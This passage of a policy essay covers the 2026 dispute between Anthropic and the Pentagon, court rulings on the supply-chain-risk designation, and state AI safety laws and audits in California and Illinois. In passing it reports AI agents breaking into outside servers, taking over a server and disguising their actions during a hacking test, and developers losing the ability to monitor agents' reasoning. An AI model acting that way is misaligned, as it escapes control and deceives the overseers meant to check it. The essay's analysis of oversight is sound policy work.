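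### The ultimatum and the designation

Amodei and Michael exchanged polite emails and draft contracts from December to March, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But two events worried officials. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's part in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

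On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since it would make little sense to force a company to supply the army if that company might sabotage it.

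Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

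The label is meant for suppliers that might tamper with military systems. Later in March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures and noted in her ruling that the government had never applied the label to a domestic company.

### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order required new contracts of this kind to allow any lawful use. The deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He apologised after the memo leaked. Sam Altman said that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, according to a Wall Street Journal headline.

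Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. But some of those suppliers' employees shared the concerns. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity. Retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting the company.

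A limit that only one supplier keeps may protect very few people. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets and the Pentagon uses a similar model from another company instead, the danger is much the same. Anthropic could keep Claude out of weapons that choose targets, but it needed its rivals to refuse as well to keep unreliable AI out of them.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had issued designations against it under two different laws. In its petition (Anthropic, 2026), it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Its California lawsuit challenged the designation under a military procurement law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. In both cases, it claimed that the government had punished it for its opinions, denied it a fair chance to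 respond, and gone beyond what the law allowed.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes, in effect | No |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | The failure of the contract talks |
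| Result | Government lost on nearly every claim | Government won, 2–1 |

The Pentagon at first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a war, but by the time Lin ruled, it no longer claimed that the company had a back door into models already in use. Anthropic cannot change those models, switch them off or read what the military types into them. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

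The appeals court thought that training Claude was enough to make Anthropic a supply chain risk under the law, which covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that teaching a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive. He had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (*Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Bloomberg Government).

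Katsas's reading fits the word "manipulate" on its own, but it could cover every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government could answer that only Anthropic openly disputed what its customer wanted to do. Even so, this reading would give a defence secretary wide freedom to choose which supplier to exclude. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics company could be a supply chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

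The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin pointed out that the limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and that the government announced its measures the day after Amodei's public refusal. The appeals court found "no causal connection" between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. That finding is hard to accept, because Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The failed talks were also a cause.

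The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. In October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

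### The argument for the company

Anthropic's case starts from the premise that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks unsafe or wrong. Few in the dispute deny this. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* but agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin likewise accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. There would have been little to litigate if the two sides had simply stopped doing business in February.

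The next premise is that the developer best understands how its system fails. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, and its warning about autonomous weapons was about reliability, so this is a good reason to take the warning seriously. But the military and its cloud providers also test each Claude model before using it, and Anthropic cannot see how it performs afterwards. Officers may therefore know more than the company about how Claude fails in the field.

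Technical knowledge is a weaker basis for the limit on surveillance. Anthropic can judge whether Claude tends to collect too much information, but whether the law gives Americans enough privacy is a political question that engineers have no special authority to answer. Like any supplier, the company can still refuse on grounds of conscience, but it should then defend the refusal as a moral choice.

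The argument also assumes that the customer knows the limits in advance and can plan around them. A flat ban on two uses meets that condition, but an exception that somebody has to request by telephone during an operation does not. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond enforcing its usage policy.

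### The argument for the state

The government's case rests on the premise that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how a country defends itself. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepts this much, writing in his February statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The government must also show that Anthropic's limits amounted to a veto. They were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Hegseth weakened the claim when he said there were many other suppliers, because a customer with good alternatives can ignore one company's refusal. The claim would be stronger if Claude were hard to replace, and there is some evidence that it was. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according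 to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. Thayer argues more modestly that a military cannot plan properly if it relies on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the military to change suppliers, but not for contractors to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

The last premise is that the law already sets suitable limits. Michael told reporters that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules" because Congress does. This is persuasive where Congress has made a rule, but elsewhere "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the department and its lawyers. The Geneva talks have also produced no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and voters can't punish a government for surveillance they never hear about.

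The state has the better claim to decide what its armed forces do, and Anthropic has a good claim to decide what it sells. Neither claim justifies how Trump and Hegseth tried to punish the company across the rest of its business.

### Whether a company can act for the public

*The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by the political theorists Erman and Furendal, offers a more precise way to describe Anthropic's lack of a mandate. On its account, governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have an equal say in it, directly or through representatives. A "democratic agent" makes decisions on other people's behalf because they have authorised it to, either by voting or through a body they elected. Technology companies have no such authorisation, and they would not gain it by having good intentions or by faithfully passing on what citizens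 want.

Companies have other kinds of authority. Epistemic authority comes from being a trusted judge of what counts as knowledge, and market authority comes from economic power. Campaign groups and humanitarian bodies tend to have moral authority, which comes from pursuing goals that most people consider good. States sometimes make such a body a democratic agent by giving it a formal task, as when the Geneva Conventions gave the Red Cross a role in monitoring the laws of war. Erman and Furendal doubt that this will happen to companies with market authority. They think such companies could still be "agents of democracy", which strengthen values like accountability and transparency without having a right to govern.

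Anthropic fits this description fairly well. Its warning about autonomous weapons relied on epistemic authority and its contract on market authority, but nobody had authorised it to protect Americans from surveillance. Still, its refusal showed the public what the Pentagon wanted, and its lawsuit forced the government to produce its reasons. Erman and Furendal warn that companies may profess democratic values merely to win customers' trust. Anthropic's stand could have won such trust, but it also risked losing the company a good deal of business, so it was more than marketing.

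Their argument is about writing rules for everyone, but Anthropic was mainly refusing to make a sale, which requires no public mandate. The objection applies more strongly as a company becomes harder to replace, because its terms of sale then begin to work like public rules.

### How states take control back

Governments can also withdraw the influence they have allowed private bodies to gain. Daugirdas argues in the 2026 legal article *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private actors take part in global governance only when states allow it, and that states can later exclude them. She does not claim that states always use this power well.

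Her examples come mostly from outside AI. By 2012 the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization more money than any member state except the United States, and nearly all of it went to projects the foundation had chosen. Developing countries then led a successful effort to regulate the organisation's dealings with private bodies. Accountants' associations from ten countries founded a private board that wrote financial reporting standards, which more than a hundred countries had adopted by 2010. After critics complained that the board wasn't accountable, states gained oversight of it through a supervisory board. China welcomed its technology companies into international standards work, but its 2021 crackdown on them wiped about a trillion dollars off their value.

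Daugirdas counts the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as another example, because an administration that favours light regulation was still willing to hurt a leading developer that tried to set limits. Events since March only partly support her. The government was able to exclude Anthropic from military work, but it did not carry out its threat to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. It also kept returning to Anthropic after excluding it, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Mythos.

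The case also differs from her examples in health and accounting, where states replaced private discretion with public supervision. Here the government removed a private limit without setting a new public rule on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

### The state as customer, regulator and source of risk

As a customer, the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from OpenAI, so the limits mostly decided whose product it used.

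The same government can also damage a supplier's other business. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation. Lin's injunction prevented much of the harm, and Anthropic still listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller firm might have given in before a judge could hear its case. The injunction did not protect Anthropic from the government's other powers, such as the export controls officials used against it in June. Rivals that watched this have a reason to accept "all lawful uses" without arguing.

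Private limits would be most valuable when the state itself is the danger, such as when it uses AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens. Government enforcement can punish a careless company, but it is less dependable when the officials in charge of it want to use AI in the forbidden way. Courts and Congress can still restrain those officials, as Lin did for some of the measures. But Anthropic's contract gave it no way to learn whether the military was keeping to the limits. If an agency had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out from a leak or a news report.

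## Private auditors backed by law

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did not make anyone responsible for checking whether the military complied. Most promises AI companies make to the public have had the same weakness. Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise large developers that break their own published safety rules. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Both states leave most technical decisions to private experts but keep the power to impose penalties.

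### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The dropped provisions include a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. The experts he then convened recommended a policy of "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and he signed SB 53 that September.

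The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which contains the full text, says that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents in 2021 would fall far outside the law. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would also fall outside it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

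SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other subjects, how the company defines dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages models that only its staff use. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of these. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it required the company only to explain the change.

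Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised SB 53 for setting no minimum standard and giving no agency the power to add one. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. The group preferred New York's RAISE bill, which would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The version New York enacted that December was much closer to California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement.

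With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. This reporting is an advance on the EU AI Act, which is less useful for models that never reach the market.

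The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish these documents, makes misleading claims about its risks, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Before SB 53, outsiders could do little more than criticize a company that broke its framework. The penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a product. The lawsuit might hurt more, since a court can force the company to hand over internal documents.

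SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on how the company has responded to the report.

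OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows how narrow this protection is. Tomek Korbak's warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning might qualify under SB 53 if he gave it to his superiors and had reasonable cause to think the danger was that serious. But the law does not cover reports to METR or other outside evaluators, so an employee could lack protection for telling the evaluator he was supposed to work with about the same problem.

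### The 2026 break-ins under SB 53

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- somebody gets at a model's weights and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
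- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare break-in probably meets none of these definitions. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and the public accounts describe an agent breaking into somebody else's server without deceiving OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting them. Agents took over one of OpenAI's servers and disguised some of their actions during a hacking test that OpenAI had not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI could answer that the disguises were few and obvious, as the outside investigators found, and therefore showed no great increase in catastrophic risk.

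SB 53 may therefore not have required developers to report the two best-known cases of AI agents escaping their developer's control. New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but define incidents almost identically, so they will get the same reports sooner. Adding unauthorised access to an outside computer system to the list of reportable incidents would fix most of this problem.

The public will learn little from the reports the state does receive, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. There are good reasons to keep a weakness secret until it is repaired, but fewer to withhold the company's name a year later.

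### How much California can verify

The most thorough study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institution, published on 10 November. Scott Singer led a group of 13 writers, who see the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, so that legislators can base later laws on it rather than on guesses.

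This argument defends the lack of a minimum standard better than the usual appeal to innovation. In biology, for example, Anthropic cannot say with confidence whether its models give novices much help, so a legislator who wrote a numerical limit in 2025 would have been guessing. The argument is weaker for hacking, where a test clearly succeeds or fails. It also assumes that legislatures, which critics call slow, will later turn the evidence into stricter rules.

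SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to test a model or inspect a company. Apart from a lawsuit, verification depends on employees who speak up and on the ban on misleading statements. The Carnegie study acknowledges that California needs better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that automates AI research, which could make a quarterly summary out of date by the time it is read.

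The study's list of contributors shows how few people know this subject well. It is encouraging that one of its writers now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services, but another works for Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, both companies that SB 53 regulates. A third writer, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, one of the firms assessing OpenAI. The study discloses all of these affiliations.

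### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The main law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will then have to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have complied.

The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor's report covers any material departures from the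 law and the company's internal controls, including whether the managers in charge have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These audits would have helped with some of the failures of 2026. An auditor who asked what happened to each alarm at OpenAI might have learned that on-call staff had let a dangerous test continue. However, the auditor checks compliance, which is different from safety. Suppose a company's framework promises to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons. The auditor can check whether the company asked them and acted on the answers, but the company keeps its promise even if the questions are too easy to reveal anything.

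Anthropic has proposed a more demanding kind of review, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would examine a company's most capable models as well as its paperwork, publish any disagreement with its conclusions about the level of risk, and judge whether its redactions were appropriate.

Secrecy limits the Illinois audits too. A company may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or remove documents. The state receives the redacted report, and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* let companies redact even a copy that officials specifically requested. An auditor may therefore know about a serious failure that is hidden from the attorney general, the only person who can punish it. Letting officials read the full report in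 a secure room would protect trade secrets nearly as well as redaction does.

Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors, because accounting firms know little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. There are probably no more than a dozen large frontier developers, so a specialised auditor would rely on very few clients. The law requires every such developer to hire an auditor, so an auditor that loses one client for being too strict could find another, but a developer could also switch to a more lenient auditor.

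Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard while Congress has not acted. Developers are unlikely to build a separate safety programme for Illinois.

### Two California laws on who may audit

Illinois makes companies hire auditors but does not license the auditors. In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate private auditors without requiring any developer to use one.

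The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending one or ending its designation, for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organisations to charge the companies they assess, at market rates that do not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider a proper audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

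The stronger June version of the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and another for systems that go well beyond it. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. The final version drops the commission and both sets of standards. It also explicitly states that no company has to undergo an audit, though the June version did not require audits either. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, still calls the bill a landmark but describes its framework as voluntary. Whether any developer volunteers will probably depend on how insurers, customers and courts treat the label.

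The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits that check whether AI systems have the internal controls state law requires. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

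An auditor must turn down work if any financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests. The rule would cover Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, whose parent company Accenture makes money helping businesses adopt Claude. An earlier draft also stopped auditors from joining a company within a year of auditing it, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could apply days after finishing a favourable report.

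Together, the Illinois and California laws contain most of a working system. A developer could meet its duty in Illinois by hiring a verifier that California has approved and can disqualify. But Illinois's first audits begin in January 2028, which is also California's deadline for writing its criteria, and California's register may not open until a year later.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed this idea more fully in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It would license private regulators that show they can achieve that outcome, and require each AI company to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for clients. Government would monitor the regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients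 did too much harm.

The proposal addresses several premises of the case for private governance. Politicians still decide how much risk people should bear, as they are entitled to. Private regulators pay market salaries and can change a test in a week without asking a legislature. Companies' good intentions matter less because they must buy oversight from a private regulator. California and Illinois each have only part of this arrangement. California has created a licence but doesn't require companies to buy any oversight, while Illinois requires an audit and has no licence. Neither state has set a limit on acceptable harm.

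Competition could easily make the regulators worse, because companies may choose a more lenient one, much as banks before 2008 could shop for a credit rating. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a regulator could lose its licence. That works if government can tell a bad regulator from a good one. It could do so for self-driving cars, because there are enough accidents to count.

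The government mostly could not tell from the record of catastrophes whether a private regulator was meeting its safety target. Suppose the government allows a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000, and a lax regulator lets its clients run a yearly chance of 1 in 100. The lax regulator has a 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, chance of going ten years without a disaster. A regulator that exactly meets the target has about a 99 percent chance. In most cases both would have perfect records, and by the time the records differed, it would be too late to prevent a disaster by withdrawing the licence.

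Government would therefore have to judge regulators by smaller, more frequent events. It could count unauthorised access to outside systems, measure how long clients take to report it, or hire people to attack a client's safeguards and see how many succeed. The break-ins of 2026 suggest there would be plenty of data. These measures would miss some dangers, especially from biological weapons, where companies and their regulators get little practice.

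### An industry body and a White House accord

Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a standards body would replace the competing regulators with a single one. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or bar them from the business. Its rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can also overturn its penalties. Members must pay fees, so a firm cannot withhold money because it disliked an inspection.

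By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. An industry-funded body could pay far more than the US government's evaluators can. Developers also couldn't choose the most lenient auditor, since there would be only one. But without a law, the body could not force the most careless company to join. If it became too friendly with its members, there would be no stricter auditor to compare it with.

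The financial model has failed even when backed by law. Neither the brokers' regulator nor the commission above it caught Bernard Madoff's fraud, which came to light in 2008 when he confessed to his sons. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that finance and aviation have repeatedly shown the limits of outside assessment. She thinks evaluators' work may end up as "a checkbox exercise" unless they have measurement standards and a way to alert the right people, and companies have a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

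By contrast, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

The promises are sensible, and an external auditor is more than some of these companies had before. State law may also happen to make the promises slightly enforceable. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor under the accord could be sued in California. It could still openly abandon the accord without breaking any law.

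### What five companies want

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. The companies differ most on whether anyone should be able to stop them from releasing a model.

| Company | Power over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one option |
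| OpenAI | Builds up the existing federal testing center, without saying whether it could stop a release | Independent audits in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licence for deploying models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing |
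| Meta | Rejects review before release, but would show the government partly trained models | None mentioned |

Google's proposed standards body is weaker than the financial one it is modeled on. Brokers can lose the right to trade, whereas Google presents certification as an alternative to letting the government block a release at its discretion. Google's audits would at first check only whether a company had followed its own process, which is close to what Illinois already requires. Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators at random would do more to make them independent than anything in the state laws, because an evaluator would have no reason to please a client that did not choose it.

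Pielemeier and colleagues report that some competitors, advocates and governments have pushed back against these calls for regulation, in part by charging that the leading companies are writing their own rules. The proposals tend to suit the companies that make them. Meta argues against delays because even a month could end the United States' lead, but delays would also hurt Meta. Microsoft, with its many lawyers, can handle a licence more easily than a new competitor can. OpenAI prefers state laws that grow into a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", and this approach lets it help shape each of those laws.

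The five companies disagree even about whether the state may block a release, so they are not dictating one set of rules. Anthropic is asking for a power that could stop its own products, and OpenAI has backed a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Some of this may be support for rules the companies don't expect to face, since Crowell & Moring consider federal legislation unlikely in the near term. What happens to actual bills is a better test. In California, technology trade associations opposed SB 813, and the bill had lost its standards commission by the time it passed.

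Writing rules without the companies' input would also be foolish. Legislators can use the companies' evidence about what is technically possible while ignoring their advice about who should be able to punish them.

### Nuclear inspectors and the threat of closure

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, is the strongest precedent for letting an industry inspect itself. Its inspectors, some of them from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO revealed the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. No executive wanted his peers to see that his plant was the worst. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades, so a poor one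 could cost an operator money.

Embarrassment did not always make owners act. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company took the problem seriously only after this order. INPO then told the company that its senior management was to blame, and the top executives left the following year.

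Some of this would work for AI. Engineers from another developer would know where to look for problems, and private grades might embarrass executives who care a lot about what their rivals think of them. In September, Elon Musk similarly called for leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models. Insurers could charge badly graded developers more, if enough developers needed the insurance.

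But nuclear operators in 1979 mostly served separate areas and had little to lose by teaching each other to run a plant. AI companies sell to the same customers, and an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would return with valuable ideas. Inspectors from an independent body would be safer than rivals' employees. INPO's secrecy would also suit AI poorly. It encourages operators to be frank, and the public can tolerate it because federal inspectors watch the same plants. An AI version with secret grades and no government inspectors would require a great deal of public trust.

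So far, AI companies have also depended less on each other's good behaviour than nuclear companies have. Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry, but investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own. A deadlier accident could change that, since the nuclear industry founded INPO only after Three Mile Island.

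### Chemical companies without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of self-regulation without a threat behind it. It began in Canada in 1985, soon after a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and transport. In its early years, the American programme did not require outside inspections or set explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

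Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector had also been more likely to join.

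The study does not prove that membership made companies pollute more. King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, and their comparison would miss any improvement the programme prompted among non-members. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that a public promise and peer pressure are enough to make companies improve. A weak company has the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, and when nobody checks its performance, it can join without spending money on improvements.

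Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, complicate the lesson. One found that plants in the programme released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted for toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. The other found that the programme cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow solvent leak is only recorded in a database. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary promises may do more to prevent high-profile break-ins than to keep a biological weapons classifier working well.

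The White House accord looks more like Responsible Care than like INPO. It does include an external auditor, which the chemical programme at first lacked, but no regulator would close a company that the auditor criticises. The American chemical industry began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after trusting its members for more than a decade.

### The backstop AI still lacks

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law made both report the same figures for each plant to a public database. Researchers could not repeat the study with AI companies, because SB 53 will produce only an anonymous summary and developers test their models in different ways. If states required every large developer to publish a few comparable numbers each year, such as how many times its agents got into outside systems without permission, researchers could eventually find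 out whether audits and accords make any difference. The statistics would be crude with only a dozen companies, but better than having none.

The nuclear regulator's power to close a plant is even further from existing AI law. California and Illinois can fine a company that breaks its framework, but neither state's law lets an agency order the company to stop using a dangerous model. Federal officials came close to doing that in June with their export controls on Anthropic's models, but they were improvising with a law written for another purpose. Dario Amodei, in the essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, asks for an agency like the one that regulates aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a model's release. Such an agency would be a proper backstop if it had enough experts to know when to use that power and some protection from presidents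 who want to use it against a company they dislike.

A weak federal law could also make matters worse by removing California's penalties and putting little in their place, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The engrossed Illinois bill offered more protection, since companies could follow federal rules instead of the state's only if those rules also required independent audits at least as strict in substance. But Congress could override that condition too. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law meets or exceeds Anthropic's proposed standards. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google takes no explicit position.
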